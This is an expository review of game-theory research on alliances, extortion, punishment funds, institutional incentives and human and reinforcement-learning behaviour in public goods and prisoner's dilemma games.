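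With suitable weights, the two kinds of alliance can enforce the same relations as long as they contain no more than half the group. A synchronized alliance with a large majority can also fix its own average payoff, which separate movers can't do. For example, with *r* = 2, eight synchronized allies in a group of ten each earn at least 0.6 when they contribute and at most 0.4 when they don't, so they can hold their average at 0.5 whatever the other two do. They have little reason to do this, since everyone earns 1 under full cooperation.

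### How large an alliance has to be

The harshest thing an alliance can do in a public goods game is to contribute nothing while the outsiders all contribute. The allies then earn *r*(*n* − *k*)/*n* each, and the outsiders earn 1 less. As the alliance grows, fewer players fill the pot, and at some point the outsiders earn nothing from their own contributions. From that size on, extortion has no upper limit. The condition is

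$$\frac{r(n-k)}{n} \le 1, \qquad\text{that is}\qquad \frac{k}{n} \ge \frac{r-1}{r}.$$

An alliance needs a third of the group for *r* = 1.5, half for *r* = 2 and three quarters for *r* = 4. The share rises with *r* because outsiders can do better on their own contributions when the good is more productive. Any alliance of this size can also fix the outsiders' average payoff at any value between the payoffs from universal defection and universal cooperation.

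The table shows how the limit rises in a group of ten. The last column is for a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

| Allies out of ten | Payoff of free-riding allies, *r* = 2 | Payoff of outsiders who all contribute | Largest extortion factor, public goods game | Largest extortion factor, volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.08 |
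| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | no limit | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.2 | −0.8 | no limit | 2 |

In the volunteer's dilemma, an alliance can earn at most *b*/(*b* − *c*) times the outsiders' average payoff, where *b* is the benefit and *c* is the cost of volunteering. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, for example, even nine allies cannot earn more than twice the payoff of a single outsider, because the outsider can volunteer in every round and earn 1, and nobody can earn more than 2. If there are several outsiders, they can take turns volunteering, which spreads the cost and brings their average payoff closer to 2. An alliance can fix the outsiders' payoff only if there is a single outsider, and only at *b* − *c*, the amount that player could secure anyway.

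The power of alliances depends heavily on the game. In a public goods game, the share of the group an alliance needs to steer the rest stays the same as the group grows, so the number of people who have to agree grows in proportion. In games where one contributor is enough to provide the benefit for everyone, forming an alliance adds little power.

### Whether the outsiders will cooperate

An alliance that enforces a payoff relation may not get anyone else to contribute. Like a single extortioner, it gives the outsiders a collective reason to cooperate but may not give each of them an individual reason.

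Members of a fair alliance contribute as often on average as the outsiders do. If Dev, an outsider, contributes one more time, the allies make a total of *k*/(*n* − *k*) extra contributions in response. These and his own contribution return *r*/(*n* − *k*) to him, so he recovers what he put in only if there are at most *r* outsiders. With *r* = 2, an alliance in a group of ten needs eight members to persuade each outsider separately, and one in a group of a hundred needs 98. An extortionate alliance responds more weakly, so it needs to be at least as large.

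An alliance can be much smaller if all *k* allies stop contributing as soon as anyone defects. By an extension of Li and Hao's argument to several players, Dev saves 1 − *r*/*n* by defecting but loses *kr*/*n*. The threat therefore deters Dev, even if all the other outsiders go on contributing, provided *k* is greater than *n*/*r* − 1. That takes five allies instead of eight in the group of ten, and fifty in a group of a hundred. But such an alliance punishes accidents as harshly as deliberate free-riding, and it also hurts outsiders who contributed.

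The outsiders can also avoid this problem by forming their own alliance. Two blocs that each act as one are in much the same position as two players. An extorted bloc does best to contribute, because it gets the whole benefit of any concession it wins.

### Extortion, fairness or generosity

Hilbe and colleagues compared fair, extortionate and generous alliances in simulations with groups of seven, *r* = 3 and *c* = 1. Fair allies used pTFT, extortionate and generous allies used strategies with a slope of 0.85, and outsiders used randomly drawn memory-one strategies. On average over 500 groups, extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair alliances produced the least inequality. Generous alliances earned the most in absolute terms once they were large enough.

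A simplified version, in which every outsider contributes in half of the rounds whatever the allies do, gives the following payoffs.

| Allies out of seven | Fair ally | Extortionate ally | Generous ally | Outsider facing a generous alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 1.96 |

Generosity overtakes the other two strategies when the alliance grows from two members to three. A contribution costs 1 and returns 3/7 to each member of the group, so three allies together get back 9/7. In general, an alliance recovers its own contributions once its size *k* exceeds *n*/*r*. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the success of generous alliances to avoiding "self-destructive vendettas", in which allies who retaliate against outsiders also hurt each other. The table supports this explanation because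 its outsiders never respond to what the allies do, so the allies gain entirely from not withholding contributions from one another.

This gives large alliances a reason to be generous, but only if the public good is productive enough. With *r* = 2, an alliance can extort without limit once it includes half the group, which is also the point at which free-riding stops earning its members more than full cooperation. With *r* = 1.5, these two points are far apart. Four allies in a group of twelve can free-ride and earn 1 each, twice what they would earn under full cooperation, while the eight steady contributors earn nothing. Extortion remains more profitable than full cooperation until the alliance has eight members, as long as the outsiders keep contributing. Less productive goods therefore give small alliances both more power to extort and more reason to do so.

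When the good is productive enough that *r* is greater than *n*/2, a single outsider can defend itself with Li and Hao's strategy, which holds every ally below the full-cooperation payoff unless everybody cooperates. To extort without limit in such a game, the alliance would need to include every player but one.

### Who would join, and who would stay

All these results assume that the allies keep their agreement. The theory doesn't model a member who promises to follow the common strategy and then contributes less, although allies face the same dilemma among themselves as the whole group does. In the group of seven, an ally gains 0.57 from each contribution it secretly skips. In a synchronized alliance the others would notice immediately, because all members are supposed to move together. In a strategy alliance each ally contributes with some probability, so one missing contribution doesn't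 prove cheating, and the others can detect it only by keeping records over many rounds.

Recruiting members is a similar problem. The table shows that outsiders earn more than the generous allies who help them. An outsider who becomes the fourth generous ally raises the group's total payoff by 0.71 but lowers their own from 1.27 to 1.18. The fifth and sixth members also lose by joining, and only the seventh gains, going from 1.96 to 2. For an alliance that starts small to grow, recruits would have to accept lower payoffs until almost everyone belonged.

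Hilbe and colleagues asked more generally when the last outsider does best to adopt the strategy of an alliance that includes everyone else, or equivalently, when that strategy is a Nash equilibrium. The outsider does best to join a generous alliance if it isn't too generous, as explained earlier, but not an extortionate one. If three players in a group of four extort with a slope of 0.8, the fourth earns 0.31 by always contributing and 0 by joining them. An extortionate alliance therefore needs some players to stay outside it, while a generous one needs nearly everyone to join. Hilbe and colleagues also point out that people who dislike inequality have little reason to leave a fair alliance, even if leaving would raise their payoff.

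They left the question of how alliances form for later research.

### Later work on forming and keeping alliances

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Anthony and colleagues studied games with a fixed total payoff. They generated 1,000 three-player games with two possible moves. In 54 per cent of them, a player who stuck to a fixed strategy could put the other two in a social dilemma, where the two would do better as allies but each had a reason not to act as one.

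In one matching game, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the other two split the prize. If all three choose alike, each gets a third. Suppose one player always makes the same choice. The other two could both choose the opposite and get half each, but whoever tried this alone would get nothing. Unless they started out allied, programs that learned independently by trial and error were steered by the committed player into copying its choice, so they got a third each instead of half. Programs that could sign contracts with each other formed alliances and outperformed those that couldn't.

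These games contain no public good, and an alliance can gain only by taking from the third player, so the result is at most an analogy for the groups discussed here. It does suggest that the theory depends heavily on the assumption of binding agreements, because most of the difficulty of forming an alliance disappears once something enforces the contracts.

*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) models coalitions without enforcement. Each individual either stays outside or joins a coalition, whose members share a project but do not agree on a strategy, and may cooperate or free-ride. Members pay a small fee and share part of the benefit among themselves, while the rest goes to everyone, including outsiders. Players have no memory and cannot punish anyone, so reciprocity plays no part.

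Vasconcelos and colleagues compared players who could calculate what their own contribution would earn them with players who saw only the average payoff of each type of behaviour. Among the second group, a single coalition tended to fail even in conditions that should have favoured cooperation. All its members receive the same benefit, so free-riders always earn more than cooperators by the amount of the contribution. Players who imitate success therefore stop contributing, even if each contribution returns more to them than they put in.

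With several smaller, overlapping coalitions, cooperators benefit more than free-riders from their contributions, since every coalition a cooperator belongs to includes at least one contributor. If contributing leaves a player better off, the average payoffs now reflect that. More people joined, and a larger share of members cooperated. The uninformed players did about as well as the informed ones.

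This result is limited because informed players in the model cooperate only if their own return on a contribution exceeds its cost. Splitting one coalition into several lets imitators discover such opportunities, but it doesn't give them a reason to contribute when doing so lowers their own payoff, as it does in the public goods game whenever *r* is less than *n*. Among informed players, when the benefit levels off at high contributions, newcomers to a successful coalition join as free-riders, and even the best coalitions include some free-riders and leave some people outside.

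Vasconcelos and colleagues also imposed the rule that keeps coalitions small and assumed that each individual behaves the same way in every coalition. Both are substantial assumptions, because members of a thriving small coalition may have reasons to merge with others, and a government that honours one agreement may well neglect another.

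## What do rewards, punishments and institutions add?

All the strategies and alliances described so far punish by withholding contributions, which also hurts players who did nothing wrong. In their 2015 study, Hilbe and colleagues suggested that, besides alliances, large groups could use extra incentives between pairs of players or central institutions that enforce cooperation. With either one, a group can penalise Dev without harming Ben and Cleo.

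### How large a fine has to be

In the four-player public goods game with *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, a player gains 0.5 per round by not contributing, so any fine above 0.5 removes the temptation. If players can pay 1 to take 3 from someone else, a fine just above 0.5 costs a lone punisher about 0.17, or about 0.06 each if three players share the cost.

A fine of fixed size can deter free-riding in a group of any size. It has to exceed *c*(1 − *r*/*n*), the net amount a player saves by not contributing, where *c* is the contribution, *r* the multiplier and *n* the group size. This amount is always less than *c*. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 2, it is 0.9 in a group of twenty, whereas a player who punishes by withholding one contribution lowers each other player's payoff by only 0.1.

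Punishing can leave the punisher better off. If Ana's fine persuades Dev to contribute, she gets back 0.5 in every round he does so, three times what she spent. But Ben and Cleo get the same 0.5 without spending anything, so each of the three would prefer that someone else did the punishing. In a group of twenty, a lone punisher spends 0.3 and gets back 0.1 per round, while eighteen others get the same benefit without punishing. Contributing to the public good while leaving the punishment to others is called second-order free-riding.

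Punishers and second-order free-riders earn the same as long as everyone contributes, so second-order free-riders can spread by drift, like the unconditional cooperators in earlier sections. Mistakes put punishers at a disadvantage. If each player accidentally defects in 1 per cent of rounds, a punisher in a group of four who fines every accidental defection loses about 0.005 per round by doing so.

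### Rewards and fines between pairs

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, had 192 people play a repeated public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each of 50 rounds, every player received 20 units and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split them equally. In 16 control groups, nothing else happened. In the other groups, players saw what each person had contributed and could then respond to each co-player separately. In 10 of these groups they could pay 4 units to take 12 from a co-player, in 11 they could pay 4 to give a co-player 12, and in 11 they could do either.

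A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 units gains 12, so one fine, or one reward withheld by a co-player, exactly cancels the gain.

Contributions fell over time in the control groups, held steady in the groups with fines only, and rose in both treatments with rewards. The groups with rewards also earned more. The poorest group in the rewards-only treatment earned more than the richest group in the fines-only treatment. Much of this difference comes from the design, because every reward creates 8 units. Mutual rewards can add 24 units per player to the 32 that full contribution pays, while fines destroy money. Earnings as a percentage of the maximum possible payoff did not differ significantly among the three treatments.

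The groups that could use both rewards and fines give better evidence on how the two compare. Those more likely to reward people who contributed at least the group average had higher contributions, even after Rand and colleagues controlled for first-round contributions. A tendency to fine low contributors made no significant difference. This comparison includes only ten groups, because everyone in the eleventh always contributed in full.

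Rewards still raise the problem of who pays for them, but repetition helps. Each pair of players faces a prisoner's dilemma in which giving a reward costs 4 and brings the partner 12, and repetition lets them reciprocate directly. Rand and colleagues report that rewards were largely ineffective in earlier experiments that limited direct reciprocity, for example by reshuffling players' identities.

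### A fund that also punishes those who don't pay

One answer to second-order free-riding is to fine the people who don't punish. But then someone has to fine those who don't fine the non-punishers, and so on. The fines are also hard to apply when everybody contributes, because nobody can then see who would have punished a defector.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, modelled a punishment fund that players pay into before the public goods game starts. Because players pay in advance, second-order free-riders are visible even when there is nobody to punish, and the fund can fine them as well as defectors.

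The model draws groups of five from a population of 100, whose members copy successful players. Each player can contribute 1, which gives the other four 3 to share. Paying into the punishment fund costs another 0.7, and each payer adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender. Players may also stay out of the game and earn 1.

If everyone contributes and pays into the punishment fund, each earns 1.3. If the fund fines only defectors, a player who contributes but doesn't pay into it earns 2, so the fund collapses. If it also fines non-payers, that player is fined 2.8 and ends up with −0.8.

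In the long run, when exploration is very rare and people always copy whoever earns more, the shares are as follows.

| Type of punishment | Contribute only | Defect | Stay out | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that fines defectors only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Individual punishers, with or without second-order fines | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% |

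Individual punishers do nearly as well as the strict fund in this test, and they earn 2 each instead of 1.3 because they spend nothing on punishment while everyone contributes. But second-order free-riders sometimes drift in, and cooperation breaks down for a while. When both kinds of punisher compete, the fund wins if second-order free-riders are fined, and individual punishers win otherwise. Sigmund and colleagues describe the fund's success as trading efficiency for stability.

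All this depends on the option to stay out. If participation is compulsory, only defectors remain. If it is optional, players leave once defectors are common, because staying out earns 1, while everyone earns 0 if all defect. Contributors can then start again while most players are staying out, which gives punishers repeated chances to become established.

Laboratory evidence supports the trade-off between stable cooperation and high payoffs. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, a punishment fund with second-order fines made cooperation more stable but lowered average payoffs so much that the players would have been better off with individual punishment.

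The order in which a fund punishes people also matters when it has too little money to punish everyone. In the experiments in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, when such a fund punished defectors first, too few people paid in for it to work. When it punished non-payers first, most people paid, and enough money was left to punish the few defectors. The order made no difference when the fund had plenty of money.

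Punishment may also be easier to sustain when the return from the public good can change. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) lets the multiplication factor vary with the make-up of the group and works out when this promotes cooperation and reduces second-order free-riding.

### Voting for an authority

People who are reluctant to punish non-punishers themselves may still agree to an authority that does it for them. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues tested this with 125 students in 25 groups of five (*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, 2014). In each round, players could take part or receive €0.40 for staying out. Participants decided whether to pay a tax for an authority and then whether to contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared among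 the participants. If anyone paid the tax, the authority fined each defector €1, more than five times the gain from defecting in a full group. A stricter version also fined tax evaders €1. The cost of the authority was mostly fixed, so the tax fell as more people paid.

Under the lenient version, paying the tax is a volunteer's dilemma, since one taxpayer is enough to protect everyone. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player pays with probability 26 per cent, so there is no authority in 23 per cent of rounds. Under the strict version, everybody pays €0.15 in the best equilibrium.

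After a practice block, the groups played five rounds under each version. Cooperation rose from 61 per cent under the lenient authority to 97 per cent under the strict one, and average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 per round.

The groups then played 15 more rounds in which they could choose between the two authorities. In ten groups, each player chose in every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other fifteen, a secret majority vote at the start decided for everyone. In the first round, most players chose against the strict authority in eight of the ten groups with individual choice, although all ten groups had earned more under it. Twelve of the fifteen voting groups chose the strict authority. Earnings averaged €0.64 with individual choice and €0.86 with majority voting.

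Players with individual choice learned over time, and the share choosing the strict authority rose from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five. In questionnaires, many said they had hoped everyone would play fair without it.

Unlike an individual choice, the vote bound everyone and lasted for all 15 rounds. Hilbe and colleagues mention both differences as possible explanations, but the experiment cannot separate them. The review *Punishment* reports other experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when the group had to agree on it.

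### Dividing a fixed budget

An institution can also reward contributors, or combine rewards with punishments. *Cooperation and evolutionary dynamics in the public goods game with institutional incentives* shows that these schemes can lead to partial or full cooperation, and that some have more than one equilibrium.

The four-player game helps explain why. In *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, every player pays a fee, and the institution spends the total either on rewards shared among the contributors or on fines shared among the defectors. If the fee is 0.3, the institution has 1.2 to spend.

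- **Rewards.** A lone contributor gets 1.2, and two get 0.6 each, more than the 0.5 that contributing costs. Three would get only 0.4 each, so cooperation stops at two players out of four.
- **Fines.** A lone defector loses 1.2, so nobody leaves full cooperation. But if all four defect, each loses only 0.3, which is not enough to make anyone start contributing.

An institution that uses only rewards or only fines needs a fee of 0.5 to make full cooperation the only outcome. Rewards are strongest when contributors are rare, and fines when defectors are rare, so it makes sense to start with rewards and then switch to fines. *First carrot, then stick* studies this kind of policy. In a large population that forms groups of four at random, an institution that switches once half the population contributes needs a fee of only about 0.27.

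*The competitive advantage of institutional reward* finds that a mixture of rewards and fines works well when players make no errors, but that rewards do best when errors are moderate or frequent. At those error rates, fines fall on players repeatedly and almost always lower the group's payoff.

In a repeated experiment, *The role of institutional incentives and the exemplar in promoting cooperation*, institutions that both rewarded and punished did significantly better than those that did only one. It is less clear how they do this. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) found that people on average did not react to rewards and punishments as such. Self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how contributions changed.

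### The cheapest incentive and the best one

Recent work asks how little an institution can spend. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, studied a population of *N* players in which an outside institution rewards every contributor or fines every defector. Without incentives, a contributor earns less than a defector by

$$c\left(1-\frac{r(N-n)}{n(N-1)}\right),$$

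whatever the number of contributors. For the four-player game in a population of 100, this is 0.515. An incentive only slightly larger is enough. With the selection strength β = 10 used earlier, one worth 0.52 keeps the population cooperating 99 per cent of the time.

The cheapest incentive is therefore the smallest one that achieves the desired level of cooperation, but it may not be the best for the population. Nguyen and colleagues define social welfare as everyone's total payoff minus what the institution spends, and they show that the incentive with the highest welfare is either zero or close to the one that just closes the gap. But when each unit the institution spends on rewards gives the recipient more than one unit, as in Rand and colleagues' experiment, larger rewards can keep raising welfare, so the best policy may cost more than the cheapest one.

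They also found that rewards beat equally efficient fines under a condition that is very easy to meet. By their formula, in a population of 100, it is enough for 9 per cent of the money spent on rewards to reach the recipients.

Two of the model's assumptions may make rewards look better than they would be in practice. The model treats a fine as a pure loss, whereas a government can keep the money. It also counts payoffs and costs only while contributors and defectors coexist. Once everyone contributes, an institution that keeps paying a reward of 0.52 spends more than half of the payoff of 1 that each player earns from cooperation, while a threat of fines costs almost nothing.

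An institution can also use rewards or fines, whichever is cheaper at the time. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), it rewards all contributors while they are few and fines all defectors once defectors are few. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, it never has to pay to reward or fine more than half the population. It must know the number of contributors at every moment.

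Payoff gaps can vary, and people may not know them. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) covers games in which the gap changes with the number of contributors, including a group game in which everyone risks a loss if contributions fall short. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) derives the mix of rewards and penalties that brings a population to a target level of cooperation at the lowest cumulative cost when players misjudge payoffs.

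### Changing the links between players

Someone who controls a network can change how strongly its members affect one another, instead of changing the payoffs for contributing. In *Steering cooperation*, Takemoto (2024) simulated 1,000 players with about eight neighbours each. They played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, rather than a group game, and copied neighbours who earned more. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and *b* for defecting against a cooperator.

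Each link had a weight, initially 1, that determined how much its game counted towards a player's payoff. At each step, Takemoto's method moved every weight slightly up or down, broadly to give successful cooperators more influence. In random networks with *b* = 1.25, weight changes of 0.15 raised the share of cooperators from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The same method can promote defection if the changes go the other way. With *b* = 1.1, changes of only 0.1 cut cooperation from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

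### Information, cost and misuse

| Proposal | What someone has to know | Who pays, and when | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines between players | Who contributed | The punisher, only when someone defects | Any player, by fining contributors |
| Rewards between players | Who contributed | The rewarder, in every round, though partners can repay it | Pairs who reward each other whatever they contribute |
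| Prepaid fund | Who contributed and who paid in | All payers, even when nobody defects | Whoever runs the fund |
| Elected authority | The same, plus the votes | Taxpayers, in every round | The majority, or the authority |
| Incentives from an outside budget | Who contributed, and how many | The institution, for each person it rewards or fines | Whoever controls the budget |
| Changes to links | Everyone's moves and payoffs, and the network | Whoever runs the network, through constant small changes | The same operator, by promoting defection |

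Rand and colleagues saw a version of the second kind of misuse in the one reward group whose contributions collapsed, where three of the six pairs still rewarded each other consistently.

Fines between players are the easiest to turn against cooperation, because players can impose them without anyone's permission. Rand and colleagues note that low contributors rarely punish high contributors in the United States and Britain but do so quite often in countries such as Greece and Oman. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reports that cooperators also become less willing to punish when their targets can retaliate, and cooperation then breaks down.

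The same paper describes a problem for models with optional participation. When players may punish anyone, not only defectors, most of those who punish contributors are people who stay out of the game, and their fines stop cooperators from spreading among the non-participants. Sigmund and colleagues left out this kind of punishment, even though their punishers can become established only because people can stay out. They also left open who would ensure that the fund was run honestly.

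## Do people and AI agents play this way?

Most people in public goods experiments reciprocate, though they tend to give a little less than the others. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr showed this in 2001 with a one-round game in groups of four. Participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. About half gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Later experiments with the same method found similar shares.

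When a group plays ten rounds and nobody can punish, people typically contribute about half their money at first and then less and less, without quite reaching zero, as Teo (2026) summarises in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Imperfect reciprocity alone would produce such a decline. If four players each start by contributing 10 of their 20 tokens, and then contribute 90 per cent of what the others averaged in the previous round, each contributes only about 4 tokens by round ten.

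The same rule also fits the definition of extortion. In the four-player game with *r* = 2, a player who contributes 90 per cent of the others' average contribution earns about 1.1 times their average payoff, just as a ZD player with a slope of 0.9 would. A merely cautious player can therefore look like a mild extortioner, which makes extortion hard to identify from behaviour alone.

### People against programmed extortioners

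Researchers can avoid this problem by programming a computer to extort and watching how people respond. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Two of the four programs were extortioners with factors of 3 and 1.5, and the other two were generous strategies with the same slopes. Against any of the four, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

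The payoffs fell close to the predicted lines, so the extortioners earned more than their opponents and the generous programs earned less than theirs. But the extortioners earned less per round (€0.192 and €0.208) than the generous programs (€0.235 and €0.237). The students cooperated with extortioners in 34 per cent of rounds and with generous programs in 68 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

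A student who cooperated 10 per cent less with the stronger extortioner lost €0.011 per round and reduced the program's payoff by €0.029. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. Simple reciprocity would lead to much the same behaviour, though, because an extortioner defects often, and the students cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds after the opponent had cooperated but in only 22 per cent of the others.

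Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger extortioner and the stronger generous program (*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 2016). They had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds and told half of them that the opponent was a computer program. Each combination of program, game length and information about the opponent had 32 students.

| Length and information | Program that earned more | Students' cooperation with the extortioner over time |
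|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, not told | Generous | No significant trend |
| 60 rounds, told | No significant difference | No significant trend |
| 500 rounds, not told | Generous, more clearly | Fell |
| 500 rounds, told | Extortionate | Rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100 |

The 60-round games with uninformed students reproduced the earlier study's result. Extortion won only in long games against people who knew they faced a machine. The programs choose their moves partly at random, so players need many rounds to learn that cooperating raises their payoff. But students who didn't know about the program cooperated less and less over time, so longer games left the extortioner worse off. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine, and informed students were indeed more willing to cooperate after the program had defected.

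In the long games with informed students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Mutual cooperation would have earned each player 3. The students' averages, calculated from the relations that the programs enforce, were about 1.65 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. The students defected in about a third of rounds against the generous program, which lowered their own score by a quarter of a point per round and the program's by about three times as much.

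### People as extortioners

People seldom seem to extort each other in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Lutz Becks and Manfred Milinski observed extortion only when they gave an extra reward to whoever earned more than the opponent, according to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021). In that paper, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo looked for settings where people extort each other more easily.

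The experiment used a game in which Player 2 is always tempted to defect, while Player 1 does best to cooperate as long as Player 2 cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Player 2 can exploit this by cooperating in half of the rounds, for example. Players met a new partner in every round. In one version, Player 1 saw only what Player 2 had done in the previous round. In the other, Player 1 saw how often Player 2 had cooperated in all earlier rounds.

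When Player 1 could see the full record, 34 per cent of the 29 people playing as Player 2 averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. The share was 59 per cent when they had to choose a strategy in advance, and zero when Player 1 saw only the last move. A single defection doesn't show whether Player 2 is keeping to a tolerable mix of cooperation and defection or has stopped cooperating, so Player 1 can't punish only those who go too far.

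D'Arcangelo and colleagues call a strategy extortionate if it earns more than mutual cooperation against an opponent who plays the best response to it. Their extortioners cooperated at a fixed rate regardless of what Player 1 did, so they did not enforce a payoff relation as a ZD player does. Unequal power also seems to encourage extortion, since *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found more of it when one player had more power than the other.

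### Elected representatives in a climate game

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested extortion in groups, using 630 students who played a collective-risk game modelled on climate negotiations. Each player starts with €40 and pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group reaches a target, which takes an average of €20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise they have a 90 per cent chance of losing it.

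The experiment had 15 groups of six players, 15 groups of eighteen, and 15 groups of eighteen divided into six "countries". Each country had one representative, who paid in for all three members. Every group played three games, and after each of the first two, the countries could re-elect or replace their representative.

Voters tended to favour selfish representatives, meaning those who paid less than the fair share. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those voted out. After the second game there was no such difference, but players who had pledged to be selfish were more likely to win the election. Re-elected selfish representatives stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

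Milinski and colleagues classify the selfish players as extortioners because these players earned more than the fair players, the others often made up for what they withheld, and they behaved consistently from one game to the next. The table shows in how many groups the fair players made up the whole shortfall.

| Groups (15 of each kind) | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
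| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In groups of six players or six representatives, fair players came to contribute more when the selfish players in their group withheld more. In groups of eighteen, fair players did not significantly compensate for selfish ones, which fits the theory that one player has less influence over a larger group.

The total of 73 games out of 135 is less informative than it looks. Making up the shortfall means reaching the target, so 73 is just the number of groups that succeeded.

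The criteria also can't distinguish an extortioner from a stubborn free-rider, who would meet them without responding to anyone. Milinski and colleagues proved that ZD strategies exist in this game. A player using an extortionate one contributes a fixed fraction of what the others averaged in the previous round. With a fraction of one half in a group of six, the others reach the target by paying about €21.80 each while the extortioner pays €10.90. But if one player never pays, the other five still do best as a group by paying €24 each and keeping €16, because paying nothing would leave them with €4 each on average.

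The data on whether selfish players responded to others are mixed. Over the three games, fair players raised their contributions and selfish ones did not, although a player who matched a fixed fraction of the others' contributions would have raised theirs too. Within the third game, selfish representatives did contribute more in later rounds, as fair ones did, but the approaching deadline could also explain that. The experiment shows that people in small groups will pay extra to cover for a selfish player when the alternative is disaster, but not that selfish players adjusted their contributions to those of others.

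### Programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring high rewards. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, studied groups of such programs playing public goods games, and in some cases successful programs replaced others. Each program keeps running estimates of the value of contributing and of not contributing. It doesn't record what the others just did, so it can't reciprocate or extort.

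The programs can still cooperate. In one five-player game, contributing cost 1 and returned 0.9 to the contributor, so it always lost money. Yet programs with a fast learning rate and little weight on future rewards contributed 85 per cent of the time. At the level of random exploration Mintz and Fu used, they would have contributed only about 45 per cent of the time if they had valued both actions correctly. Each program's reward depends mostly on the other four, which makes it hard to learn what its own contribution is worth.

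### Learning to influence how others learn

A program that learns in this way treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. A program that uses opponent shaping accounts for the others' learning and tries to influence what they learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, an algorithm that predicts how the opponent's next learning step will change the opponent's behaviour. Two LOLA programs can learn Tit-for-Tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learning programs end up defecting.

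In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested two shaping methods, LOLA and the newer SHAPER, in four games with three, four and five players. A SHAPER program plays 1,000 games of 100 rounds with co-players that learn after every game. It updates its own strategy only after the last game, so it learns which behaviour leads the others to adopt strategies that benefit it.

A single shaper among ordinary learners usually raised the group's total payoff, and SHAPER mostly did better than LOLA. But the advantage over ordinary learning shrank as players were added. With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in all four games, but its success varied in larger groups. It had the most trouble in games where a majority has to cooperate before anyone benefits.

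A likely reason for the decline in the prisoner's dilemma is that several learners change their behaviour at once, which makes it harder for each to connect the shaper's reaction with its own move. Weaker incentives don't explain the decline, because the incentives are the same at every group size. A defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, and each cooperating co-player adds 2 to a player's payoff. This is equivalent to a public goods game with *r*/*n* = 2/3, where a single player can always take away more than a defector gains.

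Adding shapers helped in some games and not in others:

- In the snowdrift game, where one cooperator is enough, more shapers raised the total payoff.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most were, they exploited the remaining learners too heavily.
- In the games that need a majority, two shapers out of three players managed to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups.

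*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that trains programs with less computation. It makes a program more likely to choose actions that benefit its co-player if the interaction has gone well for the program so far, and less likely if it has gone badly. This is close to building in reciprocity, and in the two-player prisoner's dilemma the programs learned something very like Tit-for-Tat.

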